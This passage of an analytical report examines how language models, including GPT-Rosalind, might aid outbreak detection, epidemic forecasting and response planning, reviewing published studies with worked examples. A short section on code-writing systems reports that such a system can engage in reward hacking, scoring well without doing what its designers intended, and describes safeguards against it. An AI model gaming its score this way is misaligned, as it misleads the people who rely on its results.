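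A language model can't help with the first of the five steps. If a sick person stays at home and nobody samples the sewer, the model has no text or sequence to read. At the second step, it can read far more notes and articles than a person can. It may be best suited to the third step, checking, where it could merge duplicate reports, translate local news, search for similar cases and draft questions for the local health department. It can't take swabs, but it could help interpret laboratory results. It could also draft an alert for officials, who would decide whether to send it.

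OpenAI wants AI to strengthen existing surveillance institutions rather than replace them, and it asks government partners to provide settings for validating the tools.

A language model's main advantage over older text software is flexibility. *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* explains that keyword rules miss everyday expressions and mishandle negation, so a search for "fever" may count a patient whose note reads "no fever". Classifiers trained on labelled examples do better, but they are slow to adapt to a new disease because experts must first label a large number of notes. With a language model, a health department can describe the new symptoms in plain English and start searching notes the same day.

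### Tests on clinical notes

Researchers have tested language models on several of these tasks, though with general models and not with GPT-Rosalind.

*Generative AI Uncovers Undetected Bird Flu Exposure Risks in Maryland Emergency Departments* (Kotz, 2025) describes the study closest to early detection. Katherine Goodman and colleagues at the University of Maryland used GPT-4 Turbo to look for patients who might have caught H5N1. The team gave it notes from 13,494 emergency visits in 2024 by adults with respiratory illness or conjunctivitis. The model flagged 76 notes that mentioned a risky exposure, such as work on a farm or as a butcher. Research staff reviewed these and confirmed that 14 patients had recently had contact with animals known to carry the virus.

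By that standard, 18% of the alarms were real. The university also quotes a positive predictive value of 90%, but for the easier task of finding any mention of animal exposure in a sample of 10,000 visits from 2022 and 2023, before the virus was circulating in US livestock. Animal exposure includes contact with a dog, which is of little interest to someone looking for bird flu. Both numbers are correct, but a detector's apparent accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a real alarm.

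None of the 14 patients had been tested for H5N1, so nobody knows whether any of them were infected, but the model did find people whom a doctor might have wanted to test. The review took 26 minutes of staff time and cost three cents a note, or about $400 in total. At two minutes a note, a person would have needed about 450 hours to read them all.

*Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text* (McMurry, Phelan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could improve syndromic surveillance. It compared four models with the diagnosis codes that hospitals record when a patient leaves the emergency department, measuring how well each identified 11 symptoms of respiratory infection, including cough, fever and loss of smell. Human experts supplied the correct answers.

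The team scored each method with F1, which combines the share of flagged symptoms that are real with the share of real symptoms found, and is high only if both are high. On 202 notes from Boston Children's Hospital, GPT-4 scored 91.4% and the diagnosis codes 45.1%. On 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana, GPT-4 scored 94.0% and the codes 26.9%. The researchers had not adjusted the model for the Indiana hospitals, where different doctors with different habits wrote the notes.

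The models do much better than hospitals' codes, but their scores probably overstate somewhat how accurate they would be in routine use. McMurry and colleagues deliberately chose notes with plenty of symptoms, including rare ones. In an ordinary week, most patients would not have lost their sense of smell, and a larger share of the models' findings would be wrong, for the reason explained above.

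The weakest of the four models, Llama 2, scored 81.7%, far above the codes. The team ran this open model on its own computers, and it was already old when the study appeared. Hospitals therefore seem able to extract symptoms without a frontier biology model, but they need a model that they may legally use with patients' records. The researchers left out several newer models because they couldn't access them inside the secure systems that US health-privacy law requires.

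In a larger study, *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients with possible infections. The models' accuracy was comparable to that of physicians. The researchers then grouped the patients into seven syndromes, which correlated with the source of infection and the risks of drug-resistant bacteria and death in hospital. An early-warning system could use these syndromes as a baseline and look for patients who fit none of them, although the study did not test this.

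*Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) is a useful warning about false alarms. The study tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, could identify surgical patients with infected wounds. It caught every infection and cut manual screening by 66%, but wrongly flagged about 31% of patients without an infection (a specificity of 69.4%). This is an improvement for a hospital that previously checked every patient by hand. But among the 10,000 weekly signals in the earlier example, the same error rates would produce more than 3,000 false alarms for 10 real outbreaks.

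### Tests on outbreak reports and surveillance data

Language models are also fairly good at extracting facts from official outbreak reports. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025) compared several models on WHO's Disease Outbreak News, asking each for the disease, the country, the date and the number of confirmed cases. OpenAI's GPT models performed well, but the researchers warned that cost and usage restrictions could prevent their use on the full archive. Cost is less of a problem at GPT-Rosalind's prices, but the vetting makes its use more restricted.

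Outbreaks are harder to identify from research papers. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested a system that reads papers and lists the outbreaks they describe. For Lassa fever, 83% of the outbreaks it listed were correct and it missed none. For Zika, only 49% were correct and it found 45% of those it should have. It also had trouble identifying which Zika papers described an outbreak. Of the papers it selected, 58% were correct, and it missed 29% of the relevant ones.

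Because performance differed between two diseases in the same test, a health department can't assume that a model that works for one disease will work for the next. With a new disease, there are no old reports to test the model on.

EpiGuard, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, comes closer to a complete early-warning tool. For more than 50 diseases, it collects official surveillance data, chooses a method of analysis, assigns a risk level and writes a report (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). A language model plans the work. If there are enough past data, the system tests more than 30 forecasting models on the most recent weeks and uses the one with the smallest error. If there are few or none, the language model judges the risk from official information.

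EpiGuard forecast case numbers 9.68% better than the best competing systems on Chinese data and 14.04% better on US data, but better forecasts don't necessarily mean fewer false alarms.

EpiGuard's rule for setting the risk level could produce many false alarms. It marks a disease "critical" if the latest count is in the top 10% of its historical values, or if the forecast exceeds the highest value ever recorded. If the future resembles the past, the first condition alone will be true about one week in ten. For 50 diseases with long records, that is an average of five "critical" warnings a week in a region where nothing unusual is happening. Many would reflect ordinary seasonal peaks.

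EpiGuard also relies on official sources, most of which publish weekly. It can shorten the time between publication and a written assessment, a stage where Wei and colleagues reasonably argue that manual collection and analysis cause delay. But it will rarely detect a new outbreak before the officials who publish the data.

### Is slow reading really the problem?

The main objection is that slow reading seldom delays the response. The delays usually come from late tests, missing data and the time officials take to decide, and faster reading doesn't shorten them.

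The start of the COVID-19 pandemic supports the objection. The United States and South Korea detected their first cases on the same day, 20 January 2020. US university hospitals and commercial laboratories knew how to make a working test, but federal rules barred them from using one on patients without emergency authorisation. The only authorised test, the CDC's, was giving invalid results because of contamination during manufacturing. Regulators relaxed these rules in late February. South Korea, which already had a procedure for approving tests in an emergency, was soon running about 20,000 tests a day.

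Sherwood-Randall and colleagues attribute the difference between the two countries to their institutions, and say both had the same technology. Health officials already knew about the new coronavirus by February 2020, so they did not need a language model to alert them to it. In a 2025 report on diagnostic testing, GAO likewise found that the US health department had struggled to develop accurate tests quickly, deploy them and collect complete results.

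GAO's 2026 report suggests that many of the obstacles remain. Its panel of 18 experts said that no one has the authority to direct surveillance across federal agencies. Animal-health and public-health agencies may collect data on the same disease in different ways. Health departments face burdensome data requests and use outdated systems that can't exchange information. Dairy farmers may hold back data about sick animals because they fear losing sales.

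These are the opinions of experts on a panel that met in spring 2025, and GAO neither tested nor endorsed them. But GAO's own audits are consistent with them. US law requires a network that shares public-health data in near real time, and in 2022 GAO told the health department to make it a priority. Several of GAO's recommendations on the network were still outstanding in June 2026. Agencies had also planned a working group on surveillance of diseases that spread from animals to people, but paused it to deal with the New World screwworm, a parasitic fly.

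An expert quoted in Axios' *Infectious disease threats test public health* (June 2026) believed that job cuts had also reduced disease surveillance at the federal, state and local levels. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that the tools for a modern system already exist and that the urgent work is mostly in governance, financing and institutional design.

The objection holds for the early US response to COVID-19, and probably for many other outbreaks. Suppose an agency takes one day to read a report, three to get a laboratory result and ten to decide what to do. Reading the report instantly would cut the total from 14 days to 13, while halving the decision time would cut it to nine.

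It is less convincing where nobody reads the information at all. In Maryland, the facts that might have prompted an H5N1 test were in the patients' notes, often as a passing mention of their job. Nobody had ordered a test, so the hospitals had no result to wait for. In such cases, reading the notes starts the other steps. But a flag is much more useful while the patient is still in the hospital, and Goodman's team hopes to test that kind of live use next.

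Language models could also ease some of the data problems, though they can't make states share data or farmers report sick cows. GPT-4's results in Indiana suggest that a model can turn notes from many hospitals into one consistent set of symptoms, even if the hospitals use different formats.

Interpreting the data will probably become a bigger bottleneck as sequencing spreads. A PCR laboratory that tests a sample for six pathogens gets six results, whereas a metagenomic laboratory gets a huge number of fragments, most of them harmless. This is why Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call AI the only practical way to analyse the data from the national system they propose. They also emphasise governance, and would require a person to review any alarm before officials make a consequential decision. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, another Belfer Center report, also recommends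 an AI-enabled system that combines clinical, wastewater, air and genomic data.

Staff cuts could increase or reduce the value of detection software. With fewer analysts, software that reads for them is more valuable. CDC estimates that an AI dashboard monitoring school closures will save it $2 million a year. But fewer analysts can check fewer alarms, so a health department that has lost staff should probably accept a detector that misses slightly more outbreaks but raises far fewer false alarms.

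The best way to find out whether GPT-Rosalind helps would be to run it for a season alongside an existing surveillance team, without letting its alarms influence the team. The team would record when it and the model each detected an event, how long each of the five steps took and how many hours staff spent on false alarms. Real outbreaks might be too rare for a clear result, so the organisers could add invented ones. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* used a similar method for conjunctivitis, generating artificial social-media posts whose correct classifications the researchers already knew. The organisers should also run a cheaper general model on the same data for comparison.

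## Modelling how a disease spreads

Once a health department has confirmed an outbreak, it needs to know how many people are infected now and how many will be in a few weeks. It can't count current infections directly because some infected people have no symptoms yet, some will never see a doctor, and some test results are still at the laboratory. Epidemiologists therefore estimate both numbers with models, as they did for decades before language models existed. A language model is useful here only if it makes those estimates more accurate, faster or cheaper.

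### The SEIR model

The standard textbook model, SEIR, divides a population of N people into four groups: susceptible (S), exposed (E), infectious (I) and recovered (R). Exposed people have caught the disease but can't yet pass it on. The equations below use Z instead of R for recovered people, because R already stands for the reproduction number.

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dS/dt = −βSI/N | Susceptible people catch the disease from infectious people |
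| dE/dt = βSI/N − σE | They join the exposed group, and leave it when they become infectious |
| dI/dt = σE − γI | They join the infectious group, and leave it when they recover |
| dZ/dt = γI | They join the recovered group and stay there |

Here, dS/dt is the change in S per day, and β is the number of people one infectious person infects per day when everyone else is susceptible. Exposed people become infectious at a daily rate σ, and infectious people recover at a daily rate γ. People therefore spend an average of 1/σ days exposed and 1/γ days infectious.

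Suppose each stage lasts 5 days on average, so σ and γ are both 0.2, and suppose β is 0.3. An infectious person then infects 0.3 people a day for 5 days, or 1.5 people in total. That is the reproduction number at the start of the outbreak, β/γ. Later on, some of the people whom the patient meets are already immune, so the number falls:

R = (β/γ) × (S/N)

When a third of the population is no longer susceptible, R is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, and the outbreak begins to shrink.

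Each number in the model corresponds to something real, which makes the model useful for "what if" questions. Masks lower β, for example, and early isolation shortens the time during which a patient can infect others. The model's main weakness is that it assumes everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Modellers can split the population by age or district, but every split requires more data, and data are scarce at the start of an outbreak.

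### The renewal equation

During an outbreak, a health department can't see how many people are susceptible or exposed. What it usually has is a list of cases with dates. The renewal equation works from such a list and the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes:

C(t) = R(t) × [w(1)C(t−1) + w(2)C(t−2) + w(3)C(t−3) + …]

C(t) is the number of new infections at time t, and w(1), w(2) and so on are the shares of generation intervals that last one time step, two time steps and so on. The shares add up to 1.

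Suppose 20% of intervals last one week, 50% last two and 30% last three. There were 100 new infections last week, 80 the week before and 60 the week before that. The sum in brackets is 20 + 40 + 18 = 78. If R is 1.5, there will be 1.5 × 78 = 117 new infections this week. Health departments estimate R from case counts by doing this calculation in reverse. If 117 infections occurred, they divide by 78 to get an R of 1.5.

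The equation becomes very simple if every interval lasts exactly 10 days, because each generation is then R times as large as the one before. Starting from 100 new cases:

| R | Start | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

The third generation has 100 × R³ new cases, or about 340 if R is 1.5 and 800 if R is 2. A one-third increase in R more than doubles the number of new cases because the difference compounds with each generation. This is why forecasts more than a few weeks ahead are uncertain, especially early in an outbreak, when a health department might not be able to tell an R of 1.5 from an R of 2.

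### Nowcasting

The 100 cases at the start of this projection are an estimate. Suppose the health department has received only 60 reports. Its analysts look back at older cases, whose reports have all arrived by now, and find that only 60% of those reports had arrived after the same delay. They therefore estimate that there are 60 / 0.6 = 100 cases. Estimating the current number of cases while some recent ones are still unreported is called nowcasting. In practice, analysts make the correction separately for each day, because yesterday's count is less complete than last week's.

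Without the correction, the projection for an R of 2 would be 480 cases instead of 800. Using the uncorrected count could also make a growing outbreak appear to be shrinking. If the previous generation had 67 cases, all of them reported by now, the true R is 100/67, or about 1.5, but an analyst who used the 60 reports would get 60/67, or about 0.9.

South Carolina had 997 measles cases between October 2025 and March 2026, the largest US outbreak in about 30 years. Miller, Routledge and colleagues describe in *Use of Nowcasting to Estimate Real-Time Transmission Trends During a Measles Outbreak* how CDC estimated case numbers and R during the outbreak, using a renewal model with an average generation interval of 11.7 days. For each date, the table compares the number of cases on the state's list, CDC's nowcast, and the number that later proved correct.

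| Date | Cases on the list | Nowcast (90% range) | Final count for that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 153 | 168 (125–226) | 185 |
| 6 January | 223 | 249 (197–319) | 424 |
| 16 January | 466 | 545 (430–705) | 701 |
| 27 January | 722 | 774 (641–943) | 870 |
| 10 February | 905 | 939 (803–1,107) | 945 |

In late December the reported cases seemed to be falling, but the nowcasts indicated that the outbreak was probably growing. Partly for this reason, the state kept staffing high over the holidays and began hiring more people. The nowcasts were right, as the total more than doubled in the next two weeks.

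The 6 January nowcast was the worst. The state had received reports of only 25.7% of the previous two weeks' cases, far less than expected from the usual delays, and transmission had probably jumped at holiday gatherings. The model accounted for neither, so even the top of its range was 105 cases too low, though it still got the direction of the trend right. Cases peaked on 13–14 January, but the nowcasts did not show a decline until the 27th. After that, they helped the state confirm that cases were falling and scale down its response.

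Models of disease spread are often weak at turning points. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) compared real-time estimates from the 2025 season with estimates made after it ended. For flu and RSV, the two differed most near the peak, when the real-time estimates suggested that hospital admissions were still rising.

In South Carolina, CDC used EpiNow2, an existing software package, and no language model was involved. According to CDC's *Nowcasting to support outbreak response*, the reports were ready within minutes of a new case list. The method most needed two dates for each case, the date the rash began and the date the health department heard about it. The state added the health department date only in mid-December, and up to 10% of cases on a list lacked a rash date. A language model might therefore improve a nowcast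 more by finding missing rash dates in doctors' notes than by trying to do the mathematics.

### How forecasts are scored

In the US, teams from universities, companies and government agencies send weekly predictions to public "forecast hubs" coordinated by CDC, including one for COVID-19 and a flu challenge called FluSight. Each hub combines the submissions into a single ensemble forecast. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that the flu ensemble was among the best forecasts every year, while no single type of model was consistently best.

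In the COVID-19 hub, a team does not submit a single number. It submits 23 quantiles, each a value below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability. Together they form a median and 11 ranges, such as an 80% range that should contain the outcome four times out of five. The hub scores them with the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. The score for one range is:

IS = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the range

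Here α is the probability that the outcome falls outside, so it is 0.2 for an 80% range. The full score averages over all K ranges and the error of the median, where y is the outcome and m the median:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2 × IS)] / (K + ½)

Suppose three forecasters all predict a median of 340 cases but give different 80% ranges, and 420 cases occur. With only one range each, their scores are:

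| 80% range | IS | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 250–450 | 200 | 40 |
| 320–360 | 40 + 10 × 60 = 640 | 69 |
| 100–1,000 | 900 | 87 |

The second forecaster was overconfident and the third was too vague to be useful. WIS penalises both, so it is a better measure than the median's distance from the truth, which would be the same for all three.

WIS is measured in cases, so a 10% error in California counts far more than a 10% error in Wyoming. To compare models more fairly, analysts often divide one model's score by another's (the relative WIS) or compute the score on the logarithms of the case counts, which treats equal percentage errors alike. The choice of score can change the ranking considerably. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, a flu model based on the technique behind many image generators. In the 2024–25 season it came first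 of 36 models on plain WIS but 11th on relative WIS. That one good season is limited evidence that the method works, since an older version came 24th of 27 a year earlier.

### Asking a language model for the forecast

A language model could help an epidemic modeller by making the forecast, writing and testing the modelling code, or gathering parameters from published research. Forecasting has received most of the public attention, but writing and testing code has produced the best results.

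The best-known attempt at direct forecasting is PandemicLLM, from Johns Hopkins University and others. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, trained versions of Meta's open model LLaMA 2 to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in all 50 US states. The model predicted one of five trends, from "substantial decrease" to "substantial increase", for one and three weeks ahead.

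For each state and week, the researchers wrote a description of about 300 words covering the population, health system, vaccination rates, current restrictions and circulating variants. Because language models handle long strings of numbers poorly, a separate small neural network encoded the recent hospital figures. Adding this network improved accuracy by 17–24%.

The training data ran from January 2021 to September 2022, and the test covered the following 16 weeks. The largest version predicted the right trend 57.1% of the time one week ahead and 48.6% three weeks ahead. The best of the simpler methods were right 47.1% and 37.8% of the time. At one week, the best was a rule of thumb that assumes the latest mix of trends across the states will continue.

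Accuracy improved substantially, but the probabilities improved less. On the Brier score, which measures how good the stated probabilities are (lower is better), the rule of thumb scored 0.660 one week ahead and the largest PandemicLLM scored 0.667. A hospital deciding whether to open a ward needs good probabilities as well as a best guess. The medium-sized version's stated confidence was informative but too high. When it was at least 85% confident, it was right 73% of the time one week ahead.

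When an official report appeared on the BQ.1 variant, which spread in autumn 2022, the researchers added a summary of it to the descriptions without retraining the model. This reduced the medium-sized version's errors in three-week forecasts by an average of 28%, on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. An ordinary statistical model can't use a written report like that. However, this result covers only one variant in one autumn, and the variant did what the report suggested it might.

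The published version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to 19 months and again reported better results than existing models. However, the five models used for comparison in the 2024 experiment did not include the CDC hub's ensemble, the standard a health department would care about.

Later results for direct forecasting are mixed. In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) gave a language model eight weeks of COVID-19 hospital figures for each of 60 Pennsylvania counties and asked for the next week's figure. The model followed the broad trends but did not consistently beat simple methods. One of those methods, repeating the latest week's figure, is hard to beat here partly because each figure is a 14-day average, so consecutive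 weekly figures share half their days.

Makkuni and Joshi also tried a hybrid, in which the language model predicted intensive-care beds, ventilator use, and internet searches about loss of smell, and a conventional statistical model used those predictions to forecast admissions. The hybrid was more stable than the statistical model alone, but it did not always beat the simplest methods.

How well a language model forecasts also depends on the disease. *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases* tested a small, specially trained model on monthly reports from China and the United States. The model performed roughly as well as statistical methods overall, but did better on intestinal infections and diseases from animals and worse on blood-borne ones.

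A health department would gain little by pasting its case counts into a chatbot and asking for a forecast. In the cases where language models helped with the forecast itself, researchers had trained them for the task or combined them with a statistical model.

### Having it write the modelling code

In September 2025 Google published a system that uses a language model differently. Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe, writes forecasting programs and never makes a forecast itself. It works in a loop:

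1. Researchers supply a task, a way to score the results and, optionally, ideas from published papers.
2. The language model rewrites an existing program to try to improve its score.
3. The system runs the new program and records the score.
4. A search algorithm picks which program to modify next. It favours high scorers but also tries less explored ones, so it can go back when an approach stops improving.

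Google tested ERA on forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA developed programs that did well on the previous six weeks, and the best one forecast up to three weeks ahead. ERA's average WIS was 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble. ERA also rebuilt eight existing teams' methods from short public descriptions, and six of its versions outperformed the originals.

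This was a retrospective test, and Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found a serious flaw in it. Hospitals often correct their figures weeks later. The teams in the hub had to forecast from the uncorrected figures available at the time, whereas ERA used the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the most recent figure had later changed:

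| Later change in the latest figure | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble performed equally well where the figures had barely changed. ERA's advantage was largest where the hub's teams had the worst data. Forecasts for 28 December 2024 alone accounted for 28% of the total gain, because holiday figures are especially unreliable. Aygün and colleagues had argued that the improvement came from better prediction rather than a statistical artefact. Bracher and Funk's evidence against this is convincing, though they point out that matching the ensemble is still impressive.

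Google then ran a fairer test. From November 2025 it submitted real-time forecasts to the US hubs every week, using the same incomplete data as the other forecasters. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system matched or outperformed the hubs' ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV. According to Bracher and Funk, it ranked first on the leader board for all three diseases. Google had also changed the method to combine several machine-written programs instead of choosing one.

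This is the strongest evidence that language models can improve epidemic forecasts. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, is an author of Google Research (2026), which discloses that he is also a consultant on the project. His involvement is less of a concern because anyone can recompute the scores from the submitted forecasts and the hospital data. The bigger limitation is that the results cover only one season, and rankings can change a lot between seasons, as when Influpaint rose from 24th to first.

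ERA writes its programs with Gemini, Google's general model, so the best result in this field did not depend on a language model specially trained in biology. This is a further reason to doubt that GPT-Rosalind's extra training would help much with forecasting. The scoring loop seems to matter more, and a team could build a similar one around GPT-Rosalind or any other model that writes good code.

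Other systems automate more of the research. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that review the literature, derive equations, run simulations and write a paper, at an average cost of $1.57 per study. The system used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Its developers used both human experts and another language model to judge quality. At that price, a health department could afford hundreds of studies, but someone would have to check which ones were correct.

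On 10 November 2026 AMMnet, a network of malaria modellers, held an online workshop on forecasting with OpenAI's Codex. Participants received the first eight observations from a real measles outbreak, taken two weeks apart, and forecast the next eight. According to AMMnet's *Working with an AI Coding Agent*, they had to write clear instructions, look for missing data, consider up to three models, and question the code and its assumptions.

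The workshop was a training exercise, not a controlled test. AMMnet's account gives no accuracy scores or comparison with people working without Codex, and it doesn't mention GPT-Rosalind. The task was also much harder than the hubs'. Sixteen weeks is nine or ten measles generations. Over that time, if the true R stayed at 1.5 and a participant assumed 1.3, the forecast for the last observation would be about a quarter of the true value. Participants could learn more from working out how uncertain the forecast was than from the forecast itself.

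### Having it gather the parameters

In a new outbreak, modellers often have to borrow numbers, such as the generation interval or the time from infection to symptoms, from earlier outbreaks. These numbers are scattered across many papers, so finding them is slow, but language models can read the papers quickly.

Errors in the generation interval can badly distort estimates of R. Suppose cases grow by 50% every 10 days. R is 1.5 if the generation interval is 10 days, about 1.2 if it is 5 days, and about 1.8 if it is 15 days. The case counts are the same in all three outbreaks, but the one with the 15-day interval needs much stronger measures than the one with the 5-day interval.

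Papers also use similar terms for different things. The SEIR model uses the latent period, the time from infection until a person becomes infectious, but many papers report the incubation period, the time from infection until symptoms appear. People with measles can infect others about four days before the rash, so a language model that entered the time to rash would start each simulated patient's infectious period several days late.

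Spread modelling has much less evidence behind it than outbreak detection or emergency planning. *PandemIQ Llama* describes a small open model that researchers trained further on more than 500,000 documents about pandemics and tested with questions about 1,508 news reports of outbreaks. *Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models* (2024) found that combining several language models improved the extraction of facts from outbreak texts. Extracting a case count from a news report is easier than deciding which of six published generation intervals suits a new outbreak. The system that listed outbreaks from research papers missed many Zika outbreaks, so modellers should expect gaps in a list of parameters too.

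A modeller could reasonably have a language model return each value with the sentence it came from, the population studied and the definition used. The modeller could then check ten values in about an hour, instead of spending days looking for them. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind to search scientific literature, which might be more useful here than in forecasting.

### Changes in behaviour

Forecasting models are fitted to past data, so they tend to fail when people's behaviour changes. The South Carolina nowcasts were least accurate after the holiday gatherings. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026) warns that even ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes, and notes that accuracy fell during such changes in the 2025–26 season. Hospitals most need forecasts in those weeks. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it, for example if officials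 predict a large wave and people prevent it by staying at home.

One reply is that language models can use written reports of changes before those changes show up in the case counts. A statistical model picks up a school closure when infections start to fall, while a language model can use the announcement itself. PandemicLLM's result with BQ.1 supports this for a new variant. It's less clear that this would work for behaviour, since announcing a rule doesn't show how many people will obey it.

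Planners can also consider several scenarios instead of relying on a single forecast. CDC publishes scenarios alongside its forecasts to show what would happen under stated assumptions. For the 2025–26 season, CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season* presents two scenarios for the COVID-19 peak, one in which a variant that evades immunity appears and one in which it does not. A scenario can be useful even if its assumption turns out to be false, as long as planners know what was assumed. Language models could help by making it easier to run dozens of scenarios instead of two.

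Neither reply solves the problem completely. In its August 2025 outlook for the autumn, CDC expected the combined peak in hospital admissions to be within 20% of the previous season's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the total was within the expected range but that the individual diseases did not behave as the experts had expected. The outlook would have been good enough for a hospital planning its total number of beds, but might not have been for one ordering flu drugs.

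### Whether the model has already seen the answers

A language model tested on the COVID-19 waves of 2021 may have been trained on thousands of articles about them. Its forecasts could then be accurate partly because it had memorized what happened, in which case it would do worse on a new disease.

The data used to train PandemicLLM probably included little about the period it was tested on. The model is built on LLaMA 2, and Meta gives September 2022 as the cut-off for most of LLaMA 2's training data. The 16-week test started that month. Newer models tested on the same period could have been trained on reports of what happened. In the Pennsylvania study, the model's training data could have included reports of the waves it was predicting, but it still did not consistently beat simple methods.

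A language model that writes code is somewhat better protected, because the finished program contains only equations and settings. But the model could still choose a method because it has read that the method worked well that winter.

Corrected data cause the same kind of problem even without any memory, as ERA's first test showed. They could also affect the one case in which EpiGuard, the early-warning system from Shanghai, seemed to anticipate an outbreak. Wei and colleagues used 12 weeks of cyclosporiasis case counts to forecast the next four. Cyclosporiasis is an intestinal infection that people usually catch from contaminated food. The forecast rose before the official outbreak notice, but if the counts included reports that arrived later, nobody could have made that forecast at the time. A single success also doesn't show how many forecast rises were not followed by an outbreak.

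The best answer is to score forecasts of events that have not happened yet, as Bracher and Funk recommend. Where researchers must use past data, they should rebuild the figures exactly as they stood on each forecast date. Since the hubs are open to new teams, a developer in Rosalind Biodefense could submit weekly flu forecasts this winter and have a public score by the summer.

Such a score would be good evidence about seasonal diseases in the United States, which have years of data and regular reporting. It would be weaker evidence about a new disease or an outbreak in a region with few laboratories. The nearest test so far is RSV. Google's system had little past data on it but, according to Martinson and colleagues, still performed well. But RSV, unlike a new virus, returns every winter in much the same pattern.

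### Good code with bad assumptions

Language models write code that runs, with tidy comments and attractive charts, which can make a poor disease model look trustworthy. The projection above assumed that every generation interval lasts exactly 10 days. The SEIR model with 5 days in each stage has the same average interval, but some people infect others sooner and some later. The early infections start new chains sooner, so the outbreak grows faster. With R at 2, the fixed interval gives 800 new cases on day 30 for every 100 at the start, while the SEIR model gives about 1,200 once growth is steady.

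Both programs would run without errors, and "R = 2, generation interval = 10 days" would accurately describe both. A reader would have to look at the equations to learn why the results differ by half.

A system that improves its own score can also engage in reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Martinson and colleagues found that scoring on a logarithmic scale prevented this in their system. They also had an automated judge check whether each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to use. This is a good safeguard, but a judge that is itself a language model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

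People can check the code without relying on another language model to judge it. An analyst can simulate an outbreak with an R of 1.5, feed the program the resulting case counts and see whether it recovers that value. The analyst can also change one assumption at a time and see how much the result changes. Codex or GPT-Rosalind could write these tests in minutes, so there is little reason to skip them.

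Scoring forecasts against later data catches some bad assumptions but not all. Over two weeks, a program that simply extends the recent trend may forecast hospital admissions as well as one that represents infection correctly. But the trend program cannot predict the effect of closing schools because it does not represent schools, and a good forecasting score would not reveal that. For such questions, someone who understands epidemics has to read the equations before anyone acts on the answer.

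## Planning the emergency response

In a response plan, officials make decisions before an outbreak so that they don't have to make them during one. A forecast of 800 cases does little to help a hospital if nobody has worked out who has the authority to open another ward or where its nurses would come from.

### What a response plan contains

The smallest part of a plan is a single task. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiPlanAgent*, describe a planning system from Shanghai that stores each task in a fixed format. This is its entry for investigating a case of dengue, a disease that mosquitoes spread:

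| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A confirmed, suspected or clinically diagnosed case |
| Work required | Record the illness and test results. Trace the patient's movements from 14 days before symptoms until isolation from mosquitoes |
| Who is responsible | The district disease-control centre, joined by the city's centre if the risk is high |
| Time limit | 24 hours |
| End point | The investigators submit their report |

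A full plan contains many entries like this. Between them, they should settle:

- what triggers each step, such as one case of Ebola or a set number of flu admissions
- who decides, including who may close a school and who takes over if that person falls ill
- how many patients hospitals can isolate and treat, counting staff as well as beds
- which supplies hospitals need, and how long the stocks would last
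- which NPIs officials would introduce, and when they would lift them
- who speaks to the public, and what they can say while the facts are uncertain

### Before the crisis and during it

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues separate readiness, which they call a "warm start", from response. The distinction matters for language models because the two jobs carry different risks.

Before a crisis, a model drafts a response plan from guidelines and accounts of past outbreaks. Staff then have weeks to compare the draft with the law, ask the hospitals whether it is realistic, rehearse it and add any steps the model left out.

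During a crisis, a model has to advise using incomplete case counts that change every day, so advice that was right may be wrong within days. Officials may act on it within the hour. IANPHI, the international association of national public-health institutes, recently revised its framework for sending extra staff to emergencies. It now treats the work as a cycle, because teams have to reassess needs and redeploy people as an emergency unfolds.

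### How many beds to prepare

Giving advice during an outbreak is difficult even when the arithmetic is easy. Suppose a district has 400 beds, and each new case needs one for a full generation interval of 10 days. The earlier projection from 100 cases gives about 340 new cases on day 30 if R is 1.5, and 800 if R is 2. The district would have about 60 beds to spare at the lower R and be 400 beds short at the higher one.

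Suppose an extra bed, with staff, costs $20,000, and the planner thinks it worth spending $100,000 to avoid leaving one patient without a bed. Whether the district should prepare 400 more beds then depends on how likely the worse course is.

| Chance that R is 2 | Expected loss without extra beds | Cost of 400 extra beds | Better choice |
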